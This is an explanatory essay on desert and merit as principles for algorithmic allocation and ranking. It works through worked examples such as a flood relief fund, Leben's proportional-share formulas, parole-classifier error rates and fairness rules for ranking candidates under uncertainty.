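# Desert and merit as principles for machine ethical decision-making

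## What it is to deserve something, and what a machine has to decide

Desert, in moral philosophy, is a person's claim to some treatment, good or bad, because of a fact about that person, usually something they have done. A student who wrote an excellent paper deserves a high grade, and someone who knowingly hurt others deserves blame. Merit is a related idea. A person merits a job or a prize by having the qualities that matter for it, whether or not they did anything to acquire them. Plato and Aristotle tied justice to what is fitting for each person, and John Stuart Mill thought most people understand justice first of all as everyone getting what they deserve. Desert and merit can now also guide the software that public agencies and firms use to help decide who receives a benefit or gets an interview. A desert or merit principle for such software is a rule or function that uses facts about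 people to assign each of them a treatment.

Suppose a town uses a program to divide a $20,000 relief fund among three applicants after a flood. Ruth has worked unpaid on the town's flood defences for ten years. The flood ruined her cellar, but she can afford the repair. Tomas and Idris both lost their homes and have no savings, but Idris had let his insurance lapse after two warnings and spent the premium money on a boat. If the program pays by past contribution, Ruth gets the most. If it pays by need, Tomas and Idris get equal amounts and Ruth gets nothing. If it counts fault for one's own hardship, Idris gets less than Tomas. The program cannot compute any payment until someone decides which of these facts matter and how much, and only some of them concern desert.

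### The three places of a desert claim

Most philosophers who write on desert accept that a full claim has the three-place form "X deserves R in virtue of Y", where X is the one who deserves, R is the treatment, and Y is the desert base, the fact that grounds the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* uses the same form with different letters. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes automated allocation in nearly the same terms, as giving amount R of a resource to client X if and only if X has attribute Y. A desert rule is a rule of this form in which Y makes X deserving of R. The shared form makes desert easy to write as code but doesn't help in finding the right Y.

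In nearly every case that matters for policy, the deserving party is a person or a group of people. In ordinary speech, people also say that an ancient city deserves to survive or that a dog deserves a treat. Which things can really deserve something depends on what desert requires. Almost anything can if having a good quality is enough, but if desert requires responsibility, only beings who can answer for what they do can deserve anything.

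R, the thing deserved, can be a good, such as a wage, a prize or compensation, or a harm, such as a fine or a prison term. It can also be neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a student who deserves a C for mediocre work. Some philosophers think deserving a harm requires more responsibility than deserving a good, and so accept desert in punishment while rejecting it in the distribution of income.

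Some would add a fourth place for the source, since Hans may deserve praise from his teacher in particular. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* argues against this because the source is already part of R, so that Hans deserves praise-from-his-teacher. The distinction matters in the flood case. Ruth plainly deserves the town's thanks, but that doesn't mean she deserves money from a fund for flood victims. A program that can only give out money can easily mistake her claim to thanks for a claim to money.

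Philosophers argue most about Y, the fact that makes X deserving. Everyone agrees that Y must be a fact about X. Nobody can deserve anything because a distant star is two billion years old. But this requirement excludes very little. It may be a fact about an innocent man that punishing him would do a lot of good, yet nobody thinks he deserves punishment for that reason. Many philosophers therefore add that Y must already be true of X when X starts to deserve something, which would rule out punishing people for crimes they have yet to commit. Even this has a loophole, because a future offender already has the property of being someone who will offend.

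The timing of Y matters a good deal for predictive software. Kuppler and colleagues mention agencies that direct supervision towards offenders with a high predicted risk of reoffending. Such a prediction may be a good reason to supervise an offender, but on the usual backward-looking view of desert, it doesn't affect what he deserves.

### Merit, entitlement, need and liability

Four other kinds of claim look like desert and often travel under its name.

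Merit and desert differ when the best-qualified applicant for a post picked up the skill without trying. She merits the post but may not deserve it. Pojman (2001), in *Justice As Desert*, argues that a person merits something because of a quality they have, and deserves something because of an act they did, intended or attempted. He imagines people born with wings in a society that needs messengers. They merit the job because they are the best at it, though they did nothing to deserve the wings. King (2012), in *Moral Responsibility and Merit*, rejects the distinction. He points out that people use the two words interchangeably and readily say that all persons deserve respect for being persons, which is not something they did. He is right about usage, but the distinction is still worth keeping for machines, because a hiring program usually has data on an applicant's qualities and very little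 on how the applicant came by them.

Entitlement comes from rules or agreements. A lottery winner is entitled to a hundred million dollars but has done nothing to deserve it. A cruel grandson may likewise inherit money he doesn't deserve under a valid will, while the kind grandson may deserve a share to which he has no legal claim. So a program that applies a fund's published criteria without error gives every applicant what they are entitled to, but the criteria may still be bad. Existing rules also can't be what makes people deserving. If they were, a strong slave would deserve to work unpaid in the cotton fields under a law that sent strong men there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this implication as reason enough to reject the idea.

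Need is harder to separate from desert. Pojman retells a case from the political theorist Robert Goodin in which two men arrive at an emergency room with the same serious injury. One caused the crash through gross recklessness, and the other is his innocent victim. Goodin thinks it would be outrageous to treat the innocent man first, even if everybody knew exactly what had happened. In that setting, treatment should depend on need rather than desert.

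Some writers call need itself a desert base, as when a sick child deserves care. One argument against this view is that desert bases are the things for which we admire or resent people, and we do not admire or resent people for being ill. The argument is weaker if desert bases also include the things for which we pity people. Treating need as a reason separate from desert keeps Tomas's claim on the fund distinct from Ruth's, which helps a designer explain why each of them is getting money.

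A person is liable to be harmed when they are responsible for a threat and, because of that responsibility, harming them to avert it would not wrong them. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) gives the example of a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save herself only by destroying the car with the driver in it. McMahan holds that the driver, though not at fault, is liable to be killed because he chose to set a heavy machine in motion knowing that there was a tiny risk. But the driver does not deserve to die. If he did, there would be a reason to kill him even when nobody was in danger, and liability gives no such reason. The difference between liability and desert matters for how automated vehicles should treat the people in a crash.

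### Whether people deserve only what they are responsible for

Under the responsibility condition, X can deserve R in virtue of Y only if X is responsible for Y. Many ordinary judgements fit this condition. A student who copied her paper from the internet does not deserve the grade, because she is not responsible for the paper's quality. An offender who was insane at the time does not deserve punishment. The condition also explains what is wrong with punishing an innocent man because it would do good. He is not responsible for the fact that his punishment would have that effect.

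The counterexamples mostly involve victims. The philosopher Fred Feldman describes restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food and deserve compensation, though all they did was eat. Someone who has suffered a gross insult deserves an apology. Some defenders of the condition reply that a theft victim's loss is at least someone's responsibility, namely the thief's, but this does not cover the victim of a tornado. Saul Smilansky offers a reply that does. He argues that a person who falls below some baseline through no fault of their own can deserve help because they are *not* responsible for the fall. A stricter defender can say that tornado victims are owed help as a matter of justice, but that "deserve" is the wrong word.

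Both replies have a drawback. Smilansky's keeps a link to responsibility by changing what the condition originally required. The stricter reply conflicts with how competent speakers talk. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same complaint about a similar move, which reclassifies such cases as merit. The entry concludes that the condition applies to some kinds of desert, most clearly punishment, but not to others. That seems the safest reading of the examples.

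The dispute affects how the relief fund assesses claims. Without the condition, losing a home to a flood can be a desert base, and Tomas both needs and deserves money. With it, his claim rests on need, and only Ruth's work and Idris's lapsed policy raise questions of desert. The condition also leads to a much larger worry, that effort and talent are themselves products of luck for which nobody is responsible.

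### Comparative and non-comparative desert

Non-comparative desert is what one person deserves, regardless of anyone else. Comparative desert requires people's shares to stand in the right relation to one another, given what each deserves. If every student in a class deserves a C, and the teacher gives one student an A for no reason and the rest a C, the rest have exactly the grades they deserve. Many people would still say they have been treated unfairly compared with the one who got the A.

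The same thing happens with harms. In *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, Avraham and Statman (2013) describe two offenders with the same record, Adam and Eve. Adam receives the punishment both deserve, and Eve receives a lighter one. Philosophers dispute whether Adam's punishment can be just. He has no complaint if only non-comparative desert counts, but if comparative desert counts too, Eve's lighter punishment gives him one, although nothing about his own case has changed.

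Designers of software that allocates by desert have to decide whether desert is comparative, and they sometimes do so without noticing. Kuppler and colleagues describe desert-based justice as minimising the absolute difference between what people deserve and what they have. Suppose two applicants each deserve $10,000 and the fund holds only $10,000. Paying one in full and the other nothing leaves a total shortfall of $10,000, and so does paying each $5,000. A program that minimises this sum scores both options the same, and may choose who gets the money by the order of rows in a file. Most people would want the even split, and comparative desert is one explanation of why.

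### The decisions and what a designer must specify

Software meets these questions in four kinds of decision:

- dividing a good, such as relief money, wages or places on a training scheme;
- selecting or ranking people, as in hiring and admissions, where merit usually matters more than desert;
- imposing risk or harm, as when a vehicle cannot avoid hitting someone, where liability comes in;
- recommending punishment, where the responsibility condition is least in doubt.

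Machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into automated systems, has mostly drawn on consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which starts from duties and rights; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Desert appears mainly in work on algorithmic fairness, often without being named. Kuppler and colleagues argue that fairness metrics built on equality of opportunity apply only when an allocation rests on deservingness, and fail when it should reflect equality, sufficiency or priority for the worse off. An agency that adopts such a metric therefore makes an assumption about desert, even if unintentionally.

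Anyone who wants to make the assumption openly has four things to specify.

The first thing to decide is the desert base, meaning what a person deserves something for. "Whoever did the work" is not specific enough, as a case from the philosopher Michael Boylan shows. One man receives a puzzle that is 80 per cent complete and finishes it. Another starts from nothing and completes 80 per cent. By the usual standard, the man who finished gets the credit, though he did a quarter as much work as the other. Judging by effort and judging by performance lead to different results here, so a designer who wants to use both must specify how much each counts.

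Effort and intention are hard to observe, so institutions tend to reward results. Pojman describes two workers who earn the same bonus for producing a hundred more widgets than average, one without effort and the other by working very hard. A program that reads only production figures cannot tell the two workers apart. It uses output as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for one that is hard to observe.

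The designer must then decide how much people deserve at each level of the desert base. Knowing that Ruth deserves more than Tomas is not enough to decide how much to pay each of them. Kuppler and colleagues note that a desert rule needs amounts on a scale where differences have a definite size and one person's amount can be compared with another's. Formulas that convert effort or contribution into shares are one way to supply these amounts.

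The machine must finally decide how to weigh desert against other reasons, including other claims of desert. Hard work towards an evil end does not make success deserved. One way to handle this is to let each base count for something and add up the results. In a program, this would be a scoring function with weights that nobody can justify, and the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the method for setting them is "pretty mysterious". The alternative is to write every exception into the base itself, so that effort counts only if it is towards a decent end, and not when the thing deserved is a grade on a paper, and so on, which would leave the programmer with an endless list of special cases.

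These settings change how the relief fund is divided. Suppose the base is years of unpaid work on the flood defences, measured by the town's sign-in sheets and valued at $500 a year. Ruth then deserves $5,000. If every household without a home must first receive $8,000, Tomas and Idris get $8,000 each and Ruth gets the remaining $4,000. If desert comes first, Ruth gets her $5,000 and the others get $7,500 each. If the designer puts need first again but halves the payment to anyone who ignored an insurance warning, Tomas gets $8,000, Idris gets $4,000 and Ruth gets her full $5,000. That leaves $3,000 in the fund even though Idris still has nowhere to live.

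## Dividing goods in proportion to effort or contribution

Valuing Ruth's work at $500 a year gives her a fixed claim on the relief fund, whatever the others have done. Many desert rules instead divide a total in proportion, so someone who did twice as much gets twice as much. The philosopher Derek Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, wrote two such rules as formulas that a program can optimise. One rewards work, and the other rewards everything a person put in, including what came to them by luck.

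### Leben's two rules

Leben imagines a central planner with some goods to divide. The formulas need these symbols:

- S is the total amount to divide, and n is the number of people.
- d is a possible division, a list of shares that add up to S. Person x's share is dₓ.
- Rₓ is the resources that x contributed to production.
- Wₓ is the part of Rₓ that came from x's work, and Lₓ is the part that came from luck, so Rₓ = Lₓ + Wₓ.
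- Fₓ is x's fair share, the amount x would receive in a perfectly fair division.
- ℓ is a loss function, which measures how far an actual share is from the fair one.
- Σ means the sum over everyone.

Under the desert principle, fair shares are proportional to work:

Fₓ = S × Wₓ / ΣW

Under what Leben calls the libertarian principle, they are proportional to total contribution:

Fₓ = S × Rₓ / ΣR

Goods do not always divide exactly, so the planner chooses the division d that minimizes Σ ℓ(dₓ, Fₓ). An egalitarian planner would follow the same procedure but set Fₓ = S/n, so the two planners disagree morally only about F.

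Leben takes the libertarian principle from writers such as Ayn Rand, who think a rich investor has a right to a larger share than a poorer partner who worked harder but contributed less. He uses "desert" only for rewards for work, but Kuppler and colleagues list contribution, effort and sacrifice as rival desert bases for dividing the gains of cooperation. In their usage, both of Leben's formulas can express desert.

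In his example, the planner has $10 to divide between Alice and Bob. Alice contributed $3 to production, $1 from her work and $2 from luck. Bob contributed $2, all from work. If the planner divides the money in proportion to contribution, Alice gets $6 and Bob gets $4. If the planner divides it in proportion to work, Alice gets $3.33 and Bob gets $6.67.

If the planner can only pay whole dollars, the candidates under the desert principle are (3,7) and (4,6). The planner should pay Alice $3 and Bob $7, because each person is then $0.33 away from the fair share, compared with $0.67 under (4,6). Leben mistakenly calls the two divisions equally good and tells the planner to choose between them at random. A lottery would make sense if the aim were to give people the right share on average rather than to choose the closest division, but it would need odds of two to one in favour of (3,7).

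Both rules depend only on ratios. If Alice and Bob both worked twice as hard for the same $10, their shares would stay the same. If only one person worked, that person gets everything. Ruth is the only one of the three flood victims who worked on the defences, so a proportional rule would give her the whole $20,000, whether she had worked for ten years or ten minutes. If nobody worked, the formula divides by zero and the planner needs another rule. Proportional division makes most sense for goods that the recipients produced together, and the flood victims did not produce the relief fund.

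Leben points out that rules in this form are fairly easy to build into machine learning, because a designer can add the loss function as a constraint on a system that otherwise optimizes for accuracy. Few researchers had done so when Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computing in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*. They class Leben's paper under "proportionalism", for which they list one applied framework and no studies of algorithms, compared with seven applied frameworks for utilitarianism.

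### Wasted effort and joint output

Leben measures work in dollars. Alice's W is the dollar her work brought in, however hard or easy the work was. If her effort had produced nothing, her W would be zero.

Suppose Carla and Dev each bake bread for eight hours. Carla's loaves sell for $600, but Dev's oven breaks down and ruins his, so he contributes nothing. If W is a part of what he contributed, his W is also zero, and Leben's desert principle gives Carla all the money. Someone who thinks people deserve reward for effort would probably split it evenly.

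One repair is to let luck be negative. If Dev's loaves would normally have sold for $600, his W is $600, his L is minus $600 and his R is zero. The equation still holds, and the desert principle now gives each baker $300. But the designer has to estimate what Dev would have sold with ordinary luck, because sales records do not contain that figure.

The reason for the waste also matters. If Dev burned the bread because he was on the phone, his loss was not bad luck. If he spent the day baking something nobody had asked for, it's unclear why Carla's sales should pay for it. And a rule that counts hours pays a slow baker more than a quick one for the same bread. So effort is plausible as a desert base only if it was, roughly, reasonable effort towards the shared task. Sacrifice, the third base on Kuppler and colleagues' list, gives Dev a separate claim, because he gave up his day however the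 bread turned out.

Individual contributions are hard to measure when people produce something jointly. Two movers earn $100 for carrying a piano that neither could lift alone. Each can claim to have contributed the full $100, because they would have earned nothing if either had stayed at home, but each contributed nothing by the measure of what they could have earned alone. A planner needs a convention for dividing the credit, such as the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which the group could have formed.

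The Alice and Bob example has the same problem. Alice puts in $3 and Bob puts in $2, and the planner has $10 to divide. The extra $5 came from combining their money. Leben's libertarian principle divides this gain in proportion to the stakes, but a planner could also return each stake and split the gain equally, which gives Alice $5.50 and Bob $4.50. Both methods reward contribution, but they attribute the gain differently, and the size of each stake is not enough to determine who produced it.

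Separating luck from work is even harder when the two multiply. Suppose Alice's natural talent lets her bake three loaves in the time an average baker takes to bake one. Every extra hour she works then adds to the part of her output that she owes to luck. To split her output into luck (L) and work (W), the designer must decide whose talent counts as normal. The economist John Roemer, whom Leben cites for the desert approach, describes a relevant method in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*. The researcher sorts people into types with roughly equal circumstances and holds them responsible for their effort. Leben says the central objection to desert principles is that nobody can properly tell luck from work, since people owe even their habit of hard work to parents, schooling and genes.

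Dividing goods by contribution is easier to defend when each person's input is separate and easy to count, as with piecework. People are arguably more responsible for their effort than for their contribution, but effort is harder to measure.

### From dollars to error rates

Leben focuses mainly on classifiers, programs that sort people into two classes, such as "high risk" and "low risk". He treats a classifier's successes and errors as goods and burdens that it distributes between groups, and asks which distribution each principle favours. His example is an imaginary program that advises on parole.

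| | White prisoners (600) | Black prisoners (200) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, reoffend | 270 | 90 |
| High-risk label, do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low-risk label, reoffend | 20 | 50 |
| Low-risk label, do not reoffend | 280 | 50 |

The program treats the groups equally by some measures. It labels half of each group high risk, which satisfies demographic parity. Its positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, is 90 per cent for both groups (270 of 300 and 90 of 100). The company Northpointe used this measure to defend COMPAS, its real risk-assessment program, against charges of racial bias.

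Other measures show large differences. The program correctly identifies 93 per cent of white reoffenders (270 of 290) but only 64 per cent of black reoffenders (90 of 140). Among those who do not reoffend, it wrongly labels 9.7 per cent of white prisoners and 16.7 per cent of black prisoners as high risk. The news organisation ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on this last measure, the false positive rate.

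The program cannot simply close all the gaps. To identify 93 per cent of the 140 black reoffenders, it would have to catch 130 of them. To keep 90 per cent of its high-risk labels correct, it would also have to mislabel about 14 of the 60 black prisoners who do not reoffend. The false positive rate for black prisoners would rise to 24 per cent, and the program would label 72 per cent of all black prisoners high-risk.

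Leben applies the libertarian principle by treating the proportion of reoffenders in each group as its "investment", which is 48.3 per cent for white prisoners and 70 per cent for black prisoners. A classifier is then unfair only if it widens the existing gap between the groups, even if past oppression caused that gap.

Whether the parole program is judged fair depends on whether racial gaps are measured as differences or ratios. The black and white false positive rates differ by 7 percentage points, well below the 22-point difference in reoffending rates, so the program seems fair if we compare differences. Leben's formula uses ratios, and by that measure the program is unfair, because the false positive rate is 1.72 times as high for black people as for white people, while the reoffending rate is only 1.45 times as high.

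A more basic difficulty is that a desert base has to be a fact about the person who deserves something, and entitlement by contribution seems to require the same. In the money example, Alice gets more because of what she put in, but here a black prisoner who will not reoffend faces a higher risk of wrongful detention because *other* black prisoners will reoffend.

### Which traits count as legitimate

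Leben's desert theorist rejects the group's reoffending rate as a basis because it may result from luck or injustice. The alternative is conditional demographic parity. It requires that people from different groups who are alike in certain legitimate traits have the same chance of receiving each label:

P(ŷ = 1 | W(X), A = a) is the same for every group a

Here ŷ is the program's label, A is the person's group, X is the data about the person, and W(X) is the set of traits in X that result from the person's own work. For parole, Leben suggests that W(X) could include prior convictions but leave out parents' education, even if it predicts reoffending very well.

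Equality of opportunity is the version in which the only legitimate trait is the actual outcome, y = 1. It requires the program to identify the same share of truly qualified people in each group. In an example Leben borrows from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a luxury hotel could satisfy demographic parity by showing an offer to wealthy white people and to an equal share of poorer black people who are unlikely to come. Equality of opportunity would require the hotel to show the offer to equal shares of the likely guests in each group. The parole program fails this test because it identifies 93 per cent of the truly qualified people in one group and 64 per cent in the other.

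Equality of opportunity works better as an account of desert in hiring than in parole. A qualified applicant may have worked for her qualifications, but reoffending lies in the future, and Leben also takes desert to depend on the past. Being labelled a likely reoffender is also a burden, so the black reoffenders whom the program misses do better than white reoffenders. White reoffenders may have the kind of complaint Adam has about Eve's lighter punishment. Black prisoners who will not reoffend have a more serious complaint, but equality of opportunity leaves them out because it applies only to people who do reoffend. Leben describes an audit toolkit, Aequitas, that avoids this problem by comparing false positives when a program punishes and false negatives when it helps. He classes that approach as compensation, although it is based on the idea that people should not suffer undeserved punishment.

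The choice of W(X) can reverse the verdict on a program. Suppose a program labels everyone with three or more convictions high risk:

- If convictions are the legitimate trait, the program passes automatically, because people with the same number of convictions always get the same label.
- If the legitimate trait is what people actually did, it may fail. Where police patrol one group's streets more heavily, the same conduct can lead to three convictions instead of two.
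- If the legitimate trait is effort given a person's background, giving the same label to two people with three convictions each may itself be unfair.

How hard someone has tried is a separate question from how likely they are to reoffend. Leben discusses a white prisoner from a privileged home and a black prisoner with a harder start, each with three convictions. A desert theorist might rate the white prisoner's effort lower and so predict a different level of risk for him. But he may have less excuse for his crimes and still be the safer one to release.

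Kuppler and colleagues describe a case where conditional parity disadvantages the people it should protect. Because of discrimination, women at a job centre are more likely to stay unemployed than men with the same experience and education. Conditional parity on those traits requires the program to predict the same risk of unemployment for both, so women get no more support than men, although they need more. They may also deserve more help because they are not responsible for the discrimination.

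The equation does not itself make the chosen trait a desert base. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) calls the trait that gives people different moral claims a "claim differentiator", and allows it to stand for desert, need or merit. A job centre that conditioned on poverty, for example, would use the same equation to base claims on need.

The equation also omits proportion. A lender could satisfy conditional parity on payment history while approving everyone who had missed payments and rejecting everyone who had paid on time, provided it did so in both groups. The metric captures part of comparative desert but leaves out non-comparative desert entirely, so comparing the groups would not show that the customers who had paid on time deserved better.

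### Whether a group can deserve an error rate

Kuppler and colleagues think prediction errors should not be distributed by desert. They accept that people may deserve different amounts of money or support, but see no obvious reason why anyone should deserve a higher chance of a mistake about what they are owed. The outcome y establishes a claim to resources and has no bearing on who should get accurate predictions. They would give everyone the same probability of error, regardless of education or other traits for which people are responsible. The parole program falls far short of this, since its predictions are correct for 92 per cent of white prisoners and 70 per cent of black prisoners.

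There is at least one exception, which is that an applicant who falsifies her records has little right to complain if the program then gets her case wrong. Her complaint is weak because of what she did, not because of her group.

Kuppler and colleagues are right that groups do not earn accuracy, but equal accuracy is too crude a goal. A program could be wrong about 10 per cent of each group while wrongly detaining everyone it misjudges in one group and wrongly releasing everyone it misjudges in the other.

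A better approach is to ask how the errors affect people with equal claims. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* recommends comparing the average benefit or harm to such people in each group. Leben's figures allow this comparison, though he uses them to illustrate consequentialism. He assumes that release has a value of 100 units to a prisoner and needless detention a value of −200. Among prisoners who do not reoffend, the average is (280 × 100 − 30 × 200) / 310, or about 71 units, for white prisoners and (50 × 100 − 10 × 200) / 60, or 50 units, for black prisoners.

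The units are invented, but the comparison gives desert a more sensible role. If harmless prisoners deserve release, they all deserve it equally, and the error rate is the risk that the program will deny it to them. Proportionality applies to the treatment itself, such as the size of a payment or the length of a sentence. The natural standard for the risk of error is that people with equal claims should face the same risk.

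### Leben's later work

Leben's later writing relies more on what people can control than on the work they do. In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023), he argues that a decision may treat two people differently only because of features that were plausibly under their control. He gives the example of Joseph, a Californian whom Bank of America refused a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. The bank had relied partly on another company's score, and Joseph could not find out how that company had calculated it. For Leben, a good explanation would show Joseph that he could have got the card by changing something within his control, and that changing an irrelevant feature would have made no difference. Carnegie Mellon University's summary gives late payments as an example of something within a person's control, and race and gender as examples of irrelevant features.

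This standard is hard to meet. Leben notes that the length of a person's credit history makes up 15 per cent of the widely used FICO score, but a 20-year-old cannot have a long credit history, however careful she is with money. Control is also not enough for desert, since people control many things that do not make them deserve anything. Leben partly allows for this by also counting some behaviour as irrelevant.

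In his book *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* (2025), Leben defends a theory of his own, based on the work of John Rawls, whereas his 2020 paper leaves companies to choose among the principles. According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, the theory's core principles include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. They require systems to be accurate enough, to avoid irrelevant attributes and to provide equal opportunity, which Leben had presented in 2020 as one option for a desert theorist. Miller again mentions parents' education as a feature whose use is open to question, along with how long people charge their phones at night. According to the publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *AI Fairness*, Leben also considers when the costs of fairness are acceptable.

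## Selecting and ranking people by merit

Leben's planners divide money, which can be split into small amounts. A job or university place goes to only one person, so a program that fills it has to choose the recipient or set each applicant's chance of getting it. Programs usually do this by merit.

The qualities that count as merit vary with the position. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, imagine eight university applicants whom an admissions officer can rank by three scores. One applicant comes first on the sum of his grades and test scores and ties for first on predicted performance in science and technology, but ties for last on predicted performance in the humanities. Another comes sixth on the sum, last in science and technology, and first in the humanities. Only the top four get interviews, so who gets one depends on which score the officer uses.

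Sorting applicants by the chosen score still leaves two problems. The score is only evidence of merit and may be wrong, and a tiny gap in merit can make a large difference to what people receive. Computer scientists have proposed several rules that deal with one or both.

### Choosing while still learning who is better

Meritocratic fairness requires that a selection rule never favour a less qualified candidate over a more qualified one, where favouring someone means giving them a higher chance of selection. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, applied this requirement to programs that choose repeatedly and learn from the results. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) summarises its aim as never favouring a worse option over a better one, even while the program is unsure how good each is.

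Suppose a delivery firm's program assigns each job to one of three couriers. After 100 jobs each, Nadia has delivered 90 per cent of her parcels on time, Owen 80 per cent and Petra 70 per cent. Luck may explain part of the differences, so the program calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each courier, a range that probably contains their true rate. The intervals are roughly 84 to 96 per cent for Nadia, 72 to 88 for Owen and 61 to 79 for Petra.

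Nadia's range overlaps with Owen's, so he may be as good as she is, and the program must give them equal chances of getting the next job. Owen's range also overlaps with Petra's, so they must have equal chances too. Nadia and Petra must therefore have equal chances, even though their ranges do not overlap and the program has good evidence that Nadia is better. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm links candidates with overlapping ranges into chains and chooses at random within the top chain until a gap opens between the ranges.

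The delay means more late deliveries for the firm. If the couriers keep performing at these rates, Nadia's range stops overlapping with Owen's only after about 190 jobs each. By then the three couriers will have made about 114 late deliveries, whereas Nadia would have made 57 if she had done all the jobs herself. An ordinary learning program would have started sending her more work much earlier. Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. In the worst case, the number of rounds a fair program needs before it performs well grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so twice as many couriers could mean waiting eight times as long.

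In return, Owen and Petra are protected against losing work because of a few unlucky days. But meritocratic fairness does little for Nadia, because a program that drew lots forever would satisfy it while giving her no better chance of work than Petra. The firm rewards Nadia because it wants parcels to arrive on time, and the fairness rule only limits how soon it can start rewarding her.

### Attention in proportion to merit

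People on a ranked list compete for attention, which falls quickly down the list. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) uses a common estimate in which the attention, or exposure, a person gets at rank j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j). The second person then gets 63 per cent as much as the first, and the tenth gets 29 per cent.

If a recruiter's search scores two candidates at 0.81 and 0.80, a program that sorts by score always ranks the first above the second. The second candidate then gets 37 per cent less attention, although their estimated merit is only 1 per cent lower. This loss is the same whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 0.5, because attention depends only on rank.

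An alternative, which Heuss and colleagues take from earlier work by Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, is to make exposure proportional to merit:

ε(i) / u(i) = ε(j) / u(j) for every pair of candidates i and j

Here ε is a candidate's average exposure over many searches and u is the candidate's merit. No single ranking can satisfy this condition for the two candidates above, so the program has to vary the order. It should put the higher-scoring candidate first in about 51 per cent of searches and the other first in the rest.

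This is Leben's proportional formula again, applied to attention instead of dollars, but attention is harder to divide. If one of two candidates is twice as good as the other, she should get twice the exposure. But even if the program always ranks her first, she gets only 1.58 times as much, so the program cannot meet the requirement.

Proportionality also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose two students have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. If the designer measures merit from zero, the students have almost equal merit and should get almost equal attention. If the designer measures it from a pass mark of 3.7, the first student has twice the merit of the second and should get twice the attention. I know of no obvious fact about grades that settles which zero to use.

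The estimate of attention may be wrong too. Heuss and colleagues discuss evidence that people look more at entries that stand out, such as an article with far more citations than its neighbours, and propose a method that avoids showing rankings where this would happen. Zehlike and colleagues found no consensus on how to define exposure. They also found that some measures leave out merit, while most of those that include it use the score as given.

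### Ranking people when merit is uncertain

Singh and colleagues think uncertainty is a main cause of unfair rankings. If employers could see merit directly, ranking by merit would be both fair and profitable. In practice they see grades, references and interviews, and a 3.9 grade average is only weak evidence that a student will do better work than one with a 3.8. Always ranking the first student above the second treats this weak evidence as proof.

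Their starting point is an axiom. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of at least ρ that A's merit equals or exceeds B's. A fair method must then have at least the same probability of treating A no worse than B. They extend it to longer lists with a number φ between 0 and 1 that sets how strictly the rule applies. A ranking method is φ-fair if, for every person x and every position k:

P(the method puts x in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is truly among the k best)

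The second probability comes from a statistical model of everyone's merit, based on the evidence. A method is fully fair when φ = 1 and unconstrained when φ = 0.

Suppose an employer has one job and two applicants, and the evidence makes A better than B with probability 0.6. A fully fair method must put A first at least 60 per cent of the time and B first at least 40 per cent of the time. These minimums add up to 100 per cent, so the method must put A first exactly 60 per cent of the time. With φ = 0.5, the minimums halve to 30 and 20 per cent, so the employer can put A first up to 80 per cent of the time.

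| Required fairness (φ) | Most often A can come first | Chance that the better applicant gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 56% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |

The last column shows what the employer loses. Under full fairness, the better applicant wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. B gains a real chance of a job for which B may well be the better choice.

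A program can produce a fully fair ranking of any length by drawing a plausible merit value for each person from the statistical model and then sorting people by these values. Each person lands in each position with exactly the probability that they hold that rank under the model. The simplest way to reach a lower φ is to use this lottery in a fraction φ of cases and the ordinary ranking in the rest. With three or more people, the optimisation method used by Singh and colleagues can often do slightly better for the employer.

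Lotteries are easier to accept for search results than for jobs. A website shows the same products thousands of times, so chances even out. An applicant who loses the draw for a single job gets nothing, and cannot easily check whether the employer drew lots honestly. Singh and colleagues accept that such a lottery is fair only before the draw, but argue that choosing a student with an average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to random, except that the employer can cite a rule. Their argument seems right where the evidence is very weak. It is less convincing for A and B, because A can reasonably object that the employer had a better guess and ignored it.

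Unlike proportional exposure, φ-fairness depends only on who is better than whom, so the designer doesn't need to choose a zero point for merit. Its drawback is that large differences in merit count no more than small ones. A funder might have to choose between a researcher whose project is certain to have a merit of 1 and another whose project has a 1 per cent chance of a huge success and is otherwise worthless. A fully fair funder can choose the second researcher at most 1 per cent of the time, even if the success would have a merit of a million. Singh and colleagues answer that a funder who cares about breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of a breakthrough. That solves the funder's problem, but it also lets an institution change who counts as more deserving of a grant by redefining what it wants.

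They give another example, in which fairness causes an extreme loss of merit. A job portal has to recommend one of eleven candidates. One comes from a familiar group and has a known merit of 1. The other ten come from a group on which the portal has little data. One of the ten has a merit of 1.1 and the other nine have a merit of 0, but the data don't show which one is better. The familiar candidate is certainly not the best, so a fully fair portal never recommends her. It recommends each of the other ten with a probability of 10 per cent, and the average merit of its recommendations is 0.11.

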